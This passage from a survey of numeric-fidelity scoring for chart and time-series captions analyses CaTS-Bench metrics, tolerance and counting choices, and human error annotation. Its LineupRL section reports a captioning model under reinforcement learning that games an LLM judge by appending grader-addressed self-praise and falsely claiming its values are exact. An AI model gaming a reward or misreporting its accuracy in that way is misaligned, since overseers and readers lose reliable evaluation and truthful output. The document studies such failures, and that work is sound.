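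Precision alone has the opposite effect. Adding a number that is less likely to be right than the caption's current average lowers the expected score, so the safest choice is to state only the number most likely to be right. Caption A could drop three of its four true numbers and still score 1.00.

The F-score's threshold also falls as the caption gets worse. If a caption scores 0.2 at a = 0.3, a guess with a 7% chance of being right improves it. If the caption scores zero, any guess improves it. An empty caption and one made up entirely of false numbers both score zero, so the F-score does not penalize a model with no reliable numbers for inventing them. The points system scores the invented caption lower than the empty one.

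For the same reason, no single weight gives wrong numbers the same penalty in every caption. If an evaluator wants a wrong number to cancel a correct one, so that a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct, the weight on precision must be 0.71 for caption A and 0.83 for caption B. If fewer than half of a caption's numbers are correct, no weight is high enough. The weight of 0.3 applied to caption B implies k = 0.27, so a wrong number subtracts about a quarter of what a correct one adds, a penalty few evaluators would choose if asked directly.

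If the references are captions, the p in these formulas is the probability that a number is both true and included in the reference. The dip to 128 in the sales data is certain, but mentioning it counts as a mistake if the reference leaves it out. A low weight on precision rewards mentioning such figures in case the reference includes them, so some of the extra numbers it encourages are harmless padding rather than inventions.

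All these rules agree when the model doesn't have to guess any numbers. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues had a model write captions with and without metadata, which included the precomputed mean, minimum, maximum and spread. 49 of 50 captions were factually accurate with the metadata, compared with 5 of 50 without it. The metadata also gave context such as units, so having to calculate the statistics may not explain the whole drop. Models tested on CaTS-Bench don't get the precomputed statistics, so the choice of rule matters most for them.

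### Guessing as a habit of training

Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary training on captions makes a model act as if it were maximising recall, even when training doesn't involve the scoring rule. During fine-tuning, the model predicts the reference caption one piece at a time. The loss at each step is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, and it is calculated the same way for digits as for other text.

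Suppose the reference continues "with a mean of 135". One model gives the words "with a mean of" a probability of 0.9. Another gives them 0.1 because it assigns more probability to the sentence ending. Their losses on these words are 0.1 and 2.3. If neither model can calculate the mean and each gives 135 a probability of 1/50, the number adds 3.9 to each loss. The first model has the lower total, and it has learned to announce a mean and fill in its best guess. It never learns to write that the mean is hard to work out, because the reference has no phrase for that.

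The references themselves nearly always mention an average. Of 4,005 test captions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also wrote the training captions, 3,930 contain a term such as "mean" or "average". A model that imitates them will state an average nearly every time, whether or not it can compute one. The argument is sound as far as the loss goes, but Zhou and colleagues' example is weak because the guessed mean in the caption on farm productivity in Malawi was within 1% of the true value.

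### What the numeric fidelity score counts

CaTS-Bench gives "accuracy" a weight of 0.3 and recall a weight of 0.7. The combined score is probably different from the F-score in the table above, despite the resemblance, because "accuracy" in CaTS-Bench doesn't mean precision.

In the thesis, accuracy is the average closeness of the matched numbers, which can't fall below 0.95. Zhou and colleagues combine it with recall in a weighted sum,

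0.3 × accuracy + 0.7 × recall,

and the first preprint uses the same formula. Since the first term is always between 0.285 and 0.3 once anything matches, the score is very nearly 0.3 + 0.7R. It is recall on a compressed scale.

The sales caption, with its false closing figure of 155, has an accuracy of 0.987 and, under the nearest-number rule, a recall of 1, so its score is

0.3 × 0.987 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.996.

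If that caption also included "up 12% on last year, with 900 orders from 37 countries", none of which is in the data, its score would still be 0.996. The program only searches the caption for matches to the reference values, so a false number with no reference value near it doesn't affect the score.

A false number that lands near a reference value adds 0.7/n to the score through recall, where n is the number of numbers in the reference caption. It may also reduce the average closeness, but that lowers the score by at most 0.0075, which is less than the gain unless the reference caption has more than 93 numbers. In practice, then, extra numbers never lower the score. In an extreme case, a "caption" could list 24 numbers, starting at 105 and each 10.5% larger than the one before, so that at least one lies within 5% of any value between 100 and 1,000. If all the reference values fall in that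 range, this caption scores at least 0.985 without using the data. No model writes like this, but training one to maximise the score would push it in that direction.

In the version published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues describe the score as a "weighted harmonic combination" and gloss accuracy as "precision of the matched numbers". They don't give a formula. If accuracy still means closeness, false numbers remain free, and the harmonic form mainly lowers the scores of captions with poor recall:

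| Recall, all matches exact | Weighted sum | Harmonic, accuracy as closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 (caption A) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 (caption B) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If accuracy means the share of the caption's numbers that are correct, the score is a true F-score and caption B gets 0.71 instead of 0.85. The wording better fits reading accuracy as closeness, because "the matched numbers" excludes any number that matches nothing. The sales caption scores 0.996 under the harmonic form too.

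Zhou and colleagues' code would show which formula they used, but a search doesn't turn up the public repository they promised in the preprint. The preprint and the published version both include a table of scores for six models against paraphrased reference captions, and the numeric scores in the two tables are the same to the fourth decimal. Either the calculation never changed and only its description did, or the published table still holds results from the old formula. Readers therefore can't assume that the published scores include any penalty for false numbers.

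The weighted sum and the harmonic form can rank models differently, even when all matches are exact. A model with recall of 0.1 on one caption and 0.9 on the next averages 0.65 under the weighted sum, while a steadier model with recall of 0.45 on both averages 0.615. Under the harmonic form, the averages are 0.532 and 0.539, so the steadier model ranks higher.

### What statistical inference accuracy counts

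In the thesis, Zhou and colleagues use statistical inference accuracy to catch invented values and the numeric score to catch missing detail. This division would be reasonable if statistical inference accuracy covered the numbers that the numeric score ignores, but it covers only four statistics. As a result, neither measure catches the false closing figure in the sales caption. The caption gets 0.996 on one measure and full marks on the other, even though it leads readers to believe that sales ended at a record high.

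The definition also leaves the denominator unclear. Zhou and colleagues report the percentage of captions in which a statistic is mentioned and within 5% of the true value, and add that omissions carry no penalty. If 20 of 100 captions state a mean, 15 of them correctly, the first half of the definition, taken literally, gives 15%, which penalises omission heavily. Dividing by the 20 attempts gives *accuracy when attempted*, 75%. Counting every omission as a pass gives 95%.

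The results suggest that the 75% reading is correct. A table in Zhou and colleagues' preprint has a dash in the standard deviation column for several models, including GPT-4o, presumably because those models never stated one. A dash makes sense only if the denominator is the number of attempts. In the same column, one model has exactly 0 and another exactly 1, which suggests that some of these percentages are based on only a few captions.

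Any score that ignores omissions has a serious weakness, because a model that states a mean once and gets it right has a perfect record. CaTS-Bench makes this worse by averaging over domains with equal weight. If a model is right 90 times out of 100 in one domain and wrong on its only attempt in another, its average is 45%, while its pooled accuracy is 89%. If it had made no attempt in the second domain, and the evaluator had left that domain out, its average would have been 90%. These figures mean little unless reported alongside the *attempt rate*, the share of captions that state the value at all.

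The published version says the measure "heavily" penalises incorrect statistics, but each wrong value earns 0 and each correct one earns 1, with no deduction. The measure is strict because it doesn't penalise omissions. As with precision alone, adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more likely to be correct than the model's average claim so far.

### The argument for favouring recall

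Zhou and colleagues defend the weight of 0.7 by arguing that, for someone making a decision, "omitting a critical data point is often more detrimental than minor rounding differences".

The comparison that matters is between an omission and a false value, such as 155 for 142. Almost any omission is surely worse than rounding, since writing 140 for 135 does the reader very little harm, but that doesn't show how omissions compare with false values. A manager who is told nothing about last month's sales can ask for the figure, while one who reads 155 has no reason to ask.

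The justification fits the thesis formula well, because accuracy there measures only rounding, and it makes sense to give rounding less weight than coverage. But anyone who sees "0.3 for accuracy, 0.7 for recall" will assume that false claims account for 30% of the score, when under the closeness definition they account for none of it.

The argument also depends on the word "critical", but recall does not measure how important a number is. Every number in the reference caption counts the same, whether it is the peak of an epidemic or an incidental detail. The reference captions also contain many numbers by design, because the two authors who edited them followed a rule to include maxima, minima, averages and percentage changes whenever relevant.

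Zhou and colleagues compared the numbers in captions before and after editing, which gives some idea of how much the choice of numbers depends on the writer. Of all the numbers in either version, the share that appear in both averages 0.74, but for Walmart sales it is 0.33. An overlap of 0.33 means that the draft has about half of the edited caption's numbers if the two contain equally many, or a third if the editors only added numbers. Additions are likely, since the edited Walmart captions are longer by about 21 tokens, or word pieces. Even if every number in such a draft were true, its numeric fidelity score against the edited caption would be only 0.41 to 0.59 under the harmonic form. Some of the edits corrected mistakes, but a good part of the "omission" penalty in that domain may be for not including the same figures the editors chose.

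The preference for recall also shows up in a third measure that Zhou and colleagues used in the thesis, where Gemini 2.0 Flash marks each caption out of 100. The instructions for numeric correctness say that "A single numerical mismatch results in a score of 0." This rule favours captions with few numbers, since each additional number could reduce the score to 0. But the worked examples in the same instructions teach the model to give partial credit to a caption with a wrong number and none to a caption with a missing one. A caption that gives one temperature as 11 degrees instead of 10, and a second temperature correctly as 14, gets 50. A caption that reports "a slight increase in sales" where the reference has 5% gets 0.

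A better argument for recall than the one about rounding is that terse captions are useless, and a score that doesn't penalize them will select for them. A reader who can easily check numbers against the source loses a minute to a wrong one but may never learn of a value the caption omits, so that reader might rationally accept caption B. This argument depends on checking being easy, though, and people mostly read captions because they would rather not go through the data.

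### The argument for favouring silence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue against rewarding guesses in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They point out that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will then outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and developers who compete on such benchmarks end up with models that bluff. Scoring by recall alone likewise sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0%.

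They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the points system above with k = t/(1 − t). At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so caption A would score 4 and caption B would score −10. The advantage over an F-score is that the threshold is the same for every answer and is given to the model beforehand, so the model can follow it.

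However, this idea is harder to apply to captions than to questions. Someone who asks a question and gets "I don't know" can see that an answer is missing, but the reader of a caption can't see what was left out and may be misled, as in the forecast that left out the hurricane. A high threshold could make this more common. Models can copy a first value or a maximum with near certainty, but they have to calculate a mean or a standard deviation. A model that states only values to which it assigns at least 75% confidence will tend to leave out the calculated ones, and there is no reason to think readers need those least.

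One could answer by charging for silence, but that brings the guesses back. Suppose that for each value the reader needs, a correct figure earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k in total and saying nothing costs o. Guessing now beats silence when

p − k(1 − p) > −o, or p > (k − o)/(1 + k).

With k = 1 and no penalty for leaving a number out, the threshold is 50%. A penalty of half a point lowers it to 25%, and a penalty of one point lowers it to zero.

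The solution is to let the caption state that a value is missing. If "the average is not given here" loses no points and leaving the average out without comment loses half a point, a model that is 30% sure of the average does best to state that it is missing, since a guess would lose 0.4 points on average and silence would lose 0.5. The threshold for guessing goes back to 50%, and the reader knows what is missing. This works only for values that the instructions or the reader's purpose require, since a caption that listed everything it left out would be unreadable.

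Neither of CaTS-Bench's measures can distinguish a caption with an explicit note that no reliable mean is available from one that omits the mean entirely. The extractor finds no value in either caption, so it returns null for both.

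## Controlled tests of numeric scores

The formulas show how a looser tolerance or a double-counted number could change a score. To find out how much such choices matter in practice, researchers change one step of the measurement and rescore the same model outputs. Some also keep the scoring fixed and change the model's input or what its training rewards.

### Tighter and looser tolerances

Carstensen (2026), in *PlotPick*, tested how well models turn the image of a chart into a table of numbers. This isn't captioning, but the scoring is much the same. A program collects the numbers in the reply, pairs them one to one with the true values and calculates an F-score with equal weights on precision and recall. Carstensen compared vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with DePlot, a small model from 2023 that does nothing but read charts. On 529 charts from PlotQA, the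 scores in percent at four tolerances were:

| System | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| DePlot | 82.8 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74.3 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.3 | 64.9 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.4 | 55.9 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 31.7 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 64.6 |

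Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first at 10%, is nearly tied with Gemini 3 Flash at 5%, and is 8 points behind both Gemini 3 Flash and DePlot at 1%. The last four systems keep the same order throughout, but the gaps between them change a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gains 30 points between 1% and 5%, while DePlot gains 4. Many of the values Haiku reads from these charts are therefore only roughly right, and this is not visible in its score at 5%. DePlot was trained on other charts in the same collection, which may explain its precision, though Carstensen did not test this.

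On 300 charts from ChartX, another synthetic collection, the tolerance mattered much less. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.3% at the strictest setting and 96.5% at the loosest, and most systems kept the same rank. The main exception was Mistral Large 3, which led DePlot by 4.7 points at 5% but was level with it at 1% and 2%. Scores were probably more stable because a third of these charts print their values next to the bars or points. A model that copies a printed number usually gets it exactly right or badly wrong, so few of its errors fall between 1% and 10%. If this explanation is right, the tolerance should matter more for the means and standard deviations in a caption, which the model has to calculate, than for first and last values.

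Carstensen also gives an example of how readings that are off by 5%, and still count as correct, can change a comparison. Suppose two groups in a medical trial have means of 20 and 22, with a standard deviation of 5. The standardised difference is 2/5, or 0.40. If a model reads the means as 21 and 20.9, the difference is −0.02 and the effect almost disappears. If it reads them as 19 and 23.1, the difference is 0.82 and the effect roughly doubles.

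### Duplicates, labels and titles

Carstensen reports recall alongside the F-score for nine vision-language models and DePlot on ChartX. The two scores never differ by more than 2 points, and they rank the ten systems identically. They are close because the systems were instructed to extract the data as a table, and most returned about as many numbers as the table held, which made precision and recall nearly equal. Someone writing a caption decides how many numbers to state, so the two scores diverge and it matters more whether a score includes precision.

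DePlot left out most of the numbers in box plots, which summarise each group of data by its median, quartiles and extremes. The box plots in this test have 26.9 different numbers on average, but DePlot returned only 5.2, apparently one per box. Even if all of those had been right, its F-score could have been no more than 32.6%. It was 24.8%, so about three quarters of the numbers it returned were right. That precision looks respectable, but the F-score also accounts for missing numbers, and DePlot's was 39 to 73 points below those of the other systems.

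Box plots have a large effect on the overall result. Across all six chart types, every vision-language model beats DePlot. Without them, seven still do, but Mistral Small 4 is level with DePlot and Mistral Large 3 is slightly behind.

Smaller decisions about counting also moved the scores:

- **Repeated values.** Carstensen's program counts a value once however often it occurs in a table. If a chart shows 100.2 and 100.9 and a model reads both as 100, the model has one number to match against two true values and misses one. Counting each occurrence separately raised Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.2 points on PlotQA but DePlot by only 0.4.
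- **Digits in labels.** The program also counts the 1 in "Q1" and the years in a header. Such digits make up between 4% and 50% of the true numbers on ChartX, depending on the chart type. Excluding them cut the lead of Mistral Large 3 over DePlot from 4.7 to 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error.
- **Titles.** DePlot starts every reply with a title, and 220 of its 300 titles on ChartX contain a number. Carstensen removed them before scoring. Leaving them in would have lowered DePlot from 74.3% to 72.8%, because a correctly copied number in a title has no partner in the table.

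Incomplete references changed the scores far more. Carstensen's PlotQA annotations hold only one series per chart, while the models returned every series. For the scores in the table above, the program picked the column or row of each reply that best fitted the annotated series. When it compared the whole reply with that series instead, scores fell from 57–89% to 25–38%, because every correct number from another series counted as an error. The order of the systems stayed the same, but the gap between DePlot and Claude Haiku 4.5 shrank from 16.8 points to 4.6. Reference captions that leave out true values, such as the dip to 128, lower any score that includes precision in the same way.

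### A different extractor

To test the extraction step of statistical inference accuracy, Zhou and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and checked whether the captioning models still ranked in the same order. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. With three extractors there are three pairs to compare for each statistic:

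| Statistic | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The published coefficients are all consistent with a ranking of 15 models. The highest, 0.989, corresponds to squared rank differences that sum to 6, as when three pairs of neighbours trade places. The lowest, 0.754, compares the rankings for the standard deviation under GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It corresponds to a sum of 138, a typical shift of three places.

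The mean gives the most stable ranking, even though a maximum is easier to recognise in a sentence. This may be because models differ more in how well they calculate means. In the main results, half of the 20 models get between 97% and 100% of their stated maxima right, so extracting a few values differently can change their order.

The top five models for the mean are the same with all three extractors, and they include the extractors themselves. Each extractor also ranks in the top five when another model does the extracting, so bias towards its own captions can't explain its place there.

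The test can't detect a mistake that all three extractors share. If each of them sometimes mistook a historical mean for the mean of the series, the rankings would agree perfectly even though the accuracies were wrong.

### The same facts in other words

A numeric score should not depend on how the reference caption is phrased. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and Llama 90B paraphrase Gemini's reference captions from four domains, with instructions to change the style completely and keep every number exactly as it was. They then scored the unchanged captions of six models against each version. The numeric fidelity scores were:

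| Captions by | Original references | GPT-4o paraphrase | Gemma paraphrase | Llama paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o | 0.656 | 0.677 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.633 | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.629 |
| QwenVL | 0.490 | 0.410 | 0.416 | 0.447 |
| Idefics 2 | 0.458 | 0.389 | 0.401 | 0.420 |

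QwenVL's score fell by up to 0.08, more than the gap between first and fourth place. Every row would be constant if the numbers had stayed the same. Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain the drop. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times on about 500 examples, most scores had a variance of around 0.000001, or a standard deviation of about 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues publish rank correlations between the original and paraphrased references for five text scores, from 0.81 for BLEU to 1.00 for one based on embeddings. They don't report a correlation for the numeric score, but it can be calculated from the table above. Under two of the paraphrases, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash swap ranks, which gives a correlation of 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. Under the third, the ranking doesn't change. The average is 0.96, so by this measure the numeric score is as robust as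 most of the others. This is a weak test, though, because four of the models score above 0.6 and two below 0.5, and no plausible rewording would mix the two groups. The size of the gap is less stable, as Claude 3 Haiku leads QwenVL by 0.14 with the original references and by 0.23 with GPT-4o's paraphrases.

The paraphrasers may have dropped some numbers, or written them in a form the program doesn't recognise, such as "fifteen percent". Either would lower the scores of sparse captions most. Suppose a reference has five numbers and the paraphrase loses one that two captions matched. A caption with four exact matches goes from 4/5 to 3/4, and under the weighted harmonic form that Zhou and colleagues describe, its score falls from 0.85 to 0.81. A caption with a single exact match goes from 1/5 to 0/4, and its score falls from 0.26 to zero.

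The same experiment also provides an accidental control, because statistical inference accuracy never uses the reference caption and so should not change when the references are paraphrased. For minima and maxima it changed by less than 0.003. For the mean, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.33, 0.54 and 0.38 in the three paraphrased conditions, even though its captions and the data were identical. Presumably the extractor returned slightly different values on each run, and so few of these captions state a mean that one or two changes were enough to shift the score.

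### More information for the model

*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* keeps the scoring fixed and varies the input. Eliza and Rahman had three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) describe 102 charts for blind and low-vision readers under four conditions:

1. the image together with its context, such as the data table, a caption or a screen-reader outline;
2. the context without the image;
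3. the image alone;
4. the image alone, with a differently worded prompt explaining that context exists but has been withheld.

The models had to label each claim as direct, derived or speculative. For the 76 charts that had a machine-readable reference, a program checked the numbers in the direct claims against it. The program accepted errors of up to 2% of the reference value or 0.5, whichever was larger.

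| Model | Matched | Unmatched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 872 | 222 | 79.7% |
| GPT | 1,738 | 461 | 79.0% |
| Llama | 654 | 263 | 71.3% |

Agreement is a form of precision, and Gemini and GPT do equally well on it. But GPT stated twice as many numbers as Gemini, with 866 more that matched and 239 more that didn't. If matched numbers add points and unmatched numbers subtract them, GPT scores higher than Gemini unless the penalty for an unmatched number is more than 3.6 times the reward for a matched one. Llama scores lower than Gemini whatever the penalty, because it has fewer matched numbers and more unmatched ones.

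Adding context to the image raised agreement by 4.5 percentage points for GPT (95% interval 0.1 to 9.2) and 6.6 for Llama (1.1 to 12.3), so the gain for GPT may be close to nothing. Gemini's gain of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. Adding the image to the context lowered Gemini's agreement by 4.8 points and made no clear difference for the other two. Telling the models that information had been withheld made no clear difference to any of them and didn't make them consistently more cautious.

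Agreement can rise because a model got more numbers right or because it stopped stating the doubtful ones. Eliza and Rahman therefore also measured claim density, the number of labelled claims per 100 words. Adding context did not change density consistently across the three models, so a general drop in the number of claims is unlikely to explain the results. However, density includes claims of every kind, while the agreement figures cover only numbers that the model labelled as direct. With context, the share of claims labelled direct rose by 10.4 points for Gemini and 6.9 for GPT. The program therefore checked a different selection of numbers, and part of any change in agreement may come from the labelling.

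A number can also be correct without matching the source table. Two models correctly counted 342 points in a chart of penguins. The table has 344 rows, but two lack a value needed to plot them. The count of 342 passes with a 2% tolerance, but an exact comparison would have marked it as an error.

### Training on a score

Rewarding a model for a high score is a more severe test than rescoring finished text, since any gap in the score becomes a way to earn reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, started from one vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it to caption line charts by reinforcement learning. The model writes several captions for a chart, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They tried three rewards, all computed with the same larger language model:

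- **Line-up.** The larger model reads the caption and the values of four series, and has to pick the series described. The three decoys are real series of the same length with a similar mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. The reward is the share of correct picks over four rounds, with the true series in a different position each time.
- **Judge.** The larger model reads the true values and grades the caption from 1 to 10. Its instructions put accuracy first, treat a confident false claim as the worst possible fault and forbid rewarding length.
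- **Questions.** The larger model answers multiple-choice questions about the series from the caption alone. Nearly all the questions ask in which time interval something happens, and none asks for an exact value.

They compared the results on several tests that played no part in the rewards or used other models as readers:

| Test | Before training | Line-up | Judge | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
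| Correct picks among four CaTS-Bench series | 75% | 89% | 69% | 60% |
| CaTS-Bench references that the caption implies | 35% | 61% | 3% | 30% |
| Error when rebuilding electricity demand from the caption | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

For the last row, a program estimated the values of a series from its caption without seeing the series. Its error was 0.87 both with an empty caption and with the caption of a different stretch of data, so the improvement comes from what the captions state about the series.

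Despite the judge's strict instructions, the model learned that it could get high grades by praising its own captions. After about 410 training steps, practically every caption was getting the top grade, which left nothing to learn from. In the final version, 99.9% of captions ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader, and these paragraphs took up 44% of the text. One caption places the first value "slightly above 60" and then states that all its values are exact. The judge could enforce its rule against confident false claims only when it recognized that a claim was false. The captions did contain some real detail, since they allowed a much better reconstruction of the series than the untrained model's captions did.

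Training on the question reward led the model to omit values. For one series of 12 points, it wrote 918 characters that mention 21 positions in time but no values. No question required a value, so omitting them did not lower the reward. The line-up model described the same series in 668 characters, with nine positions and nine values.

The line-up reward performs best, but it penalises a false number only if that number leads the reader to the wrong series. For example, the sales caption that ends at 155 instead of 142 still earns full marks if no decoy starts at 120 and peaks at 150, because the reader still picks the right series. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not guarantee every statement is correct. Their comparison with the CaTS-Bench references doesn't test numeric accuracy either, because they had removed all numbers from those references. The charts had no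 value labels, so the models had no access to the exact figures.

A variant of the experiment also shows that a higher score can accompany worse captions. The model trained with randomly chosen decoys got 98% of the way from chance to a perfect reward, compared with 87% for the model trained with similar decoys. But its captions implied only 35% of the references, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 51% for the other model. Random decoys usually differ from the described data in overall level, so a caption could earn the reward by giving only a rough level. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run could give different numbers.

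### Scored against the wrong axis

A controlled test changes one step and holds the rest fixed, so it can't reveal a mistake in the fixed part. The first version of *PlotPick* had such a mistake. The PlotQA files store the lengths of horizontal bars in a different field from the values of other charts, but Carstensen's program always read the same field. So for 427 of the 529 charts, it compared the models' replies with the category labels, which were years.

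In the first version, the six models scored between 86% and 99%. Carstensen explains in the corrected version that these scores mostly measured whether a reply contained a column of years. At a 5% tolerance, even the wrong years would have counted as correct. The same models score between 57% and 89% when their replies are compared with the actual bar lengths and plotted values, and four of them fall behind DePlot, which the first version had ranked below all six.

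The usual checks would not have raised suspicion, because correctly copied years match at any tolerance and any competent extractor finds them. In the first version, a controlled comparison of prompts seemed to show that a more detailed prompt improved scores by 1 to 3 points. With the correct values, the detailed prompt makes no measurable difference. The errors were found when Carstensen gave the paper and its code to Claude models for review.

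## Automatic scores compared with human error annotation

To test whether a score detects the mistakes a careful reader would find, researchers need texts in which people have already marked the errors. Swapping the extractor or paraphrasing the references only tests whether the score is stable.

### The basketball protocol

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people check machine-written reports of basketball games against published statistics. Their method became the standard against which other researchers tested automatic checks. It has three steps:

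1. An annotator highlights every false number, word or phrase, gives it a category and writes a correction.
2. Two more annotators do the same, separately.
3. A researcher merges their work and keeps the errors that at least two of the three marked.

The categories are incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word (such as "out-scored" for the team with fewer points), context error, not checkable and other. A context error is a statement that is literally true but misleading. Annotators judge whether a claim is true in the world, not whether it follows from the input. They would therefore mark "up 12% on last year" as an error only if it was false, and as "not checkable" if they couldn't find out whether it was true.

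Annotators need a rule for counting errors. If a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, the mistake could count as two wrong numbers or one wrong name. The instructions favour the smaller count, so annotators record one name error. Labelled matching would count two wrong numbers, and value-only matching would count none.

Good annotators were scarce. Eighteen crowdworkers took an entrance test that required finding 70% of the known errors in a text. Ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did no further work. The remaining three took 20 to 30 minutes to annotate each report of about 290 words, at a total cost of about $30 per report.

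Three annotators found 418 errors in 21 reports, including 184 wrong numbers. Their agreement on the category of an error had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But this figure covers only errors on the merged list, after the researchers had corrected breaches of the instructions. For 42 of the 184 wrong numbers, one of the three annotators had marked nothing, apparently usually because they had overlooked the error.

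*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) later checked a longer list of 1,836 errors from 90 reports. Four people reviewed the 796 errors on which the annotators hadn't fully agreed, and a majority confirmed 95% of them, so the list contains few false positives.

It is harder to tell how many errors the list is missing. An error enters the list only if two of the three annotators marked it, so every pair of annotators includes someone who did. That is why any two together almost inevitably found most of the listed errors (96% to 98%). In a better test, Thomson and colleagues planted 355 simple errors, such as a swapped player or an altered number, in 40 human-written reports. At least two annotators found 94% of these.

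The annotators also found 63 errors that the human writers made, about 1.6 per report. One writer gave a player's time on court as 43 minutes instead of 34.

The protocol gives every error the same weight, although some matter more than others. Thomson and colleagues give the example of a player with 9 rebounds. Writing 10 may be worse than writing 8, even though the relative error is the same, because 10 is a threshold in basketball statistics.

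Thomson and colleagues extended the protocol to baseball reports, German texts and descriptions of Wikipedia tables. Because it is expensive, researchers have since moved towards automation. In 2026, Song and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge errors by category, and had people validate the results.

### Which errors programs found

Thomson and Reiter first used their annotations to test the 2017 method that extracts relations from a text and compares them with the table. It found only 34% of the wrong numbers, and 43% of the number errors it reported weren't ones the human annotators had marked. Yet researchers had used this method to report scores above 90% for text generators. The method looks for the kinds of facts that the data contain, so it tends to miss invented facts of other kinds, such as a half-time score when the data only have scores by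 quarter.

The 2021 competition described in *Generation Challenges* tested how well teams' entries could find errors in 30 new reports, in which people had marked 622 errors. *Recall* is the share of the human-marked errors that an entry found, and *precision* is the share of its reported errors that were on the human list. Neither measures how much of the data a report covers, so an entry could reach 100% recall on reports that leave out nearly all of it.

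| Entry | Recall, all errors | Precision, all errors | Recall, numbers | Precision, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one person | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Laval University, program alone | 50% | 33% | 44% | 35% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% | 21% | 33% |

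The best fully automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used rules to write true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report, it picked the most similar true sentences, and a language model compared the report's sentence with them and marked the errors. It checked each sentence separately, so it couldn't detect errors that depend on the rest of the report.

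Dividing recall by precision gives the number of errors an entry reports for each real one. For every 100 wrong numbers, the Charles and Pompeu Fabra program reported 104, the Japanese entry 166 and Eurecom's 62. The Charles and Pompeu Fabra program, the best of the entries, thus got the total about right, even though it missed 22% of the wrong numbers and a quarter of its reports were false alarms. It might rank text generators correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them, but the competition didn't test this.

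All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player another's statistics. Another 26 were in comparisons between teams, such as a report of the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". In 14 cases a report called someone the "only other" player to reach some mark, which a program can check only by going through the whole team and everything the report has already mentioned. The rest required data from other games to check or were in descriptions of groups of players.

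Errors in plain numbers such as "18 points" made up 33% of all errors but only 8% of those that every program missed. In the sales example, these programs would have caught "ended at 155" fairly easily but had more trouble with "ended at a new high". The detection rates are out of date, but a score that only compares numbers still can't catch the second claim.

### Captions for charts

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, 2023) had people label the errors in each sentence of 1,187 chart captions. The error categories include wrong values, labels, trends and magnitudes (such as calling a gentle rise "sharp"). The annotators found at least one factual error in 82% of the captions. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual had a kappa of 0.63.

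Huang and colleagues then compared several automatic measures with the human judgements using Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of captions and checks whether the measure and the people put them in the same order. Full agreement gives 1, a reversed order gives −1 and no relation gives about 0. The last three columns separate the captions by the kind of system that wrote them:

| Measure | Checks the caption against | Large vision-language models | GPT-4 with an extracted table | Small fine-tuned models |
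|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | reference caption | −0.011 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| QAFactEval | reference caption | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | table extracted from the chart | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| Bard | chart | −0.014 | 0.105 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4V | chart | 0.157 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| ChartVE | chart | 0.178 | 0.091 | 0.215 |

The two text-based measures have almost no correlation with human judgement. One correlation is negative, but too close to zero to suggest that the measure scores false captions higher than true ones. The results are probably weak because reference captions leave out facts, such as the dip to 128 in the sales data.

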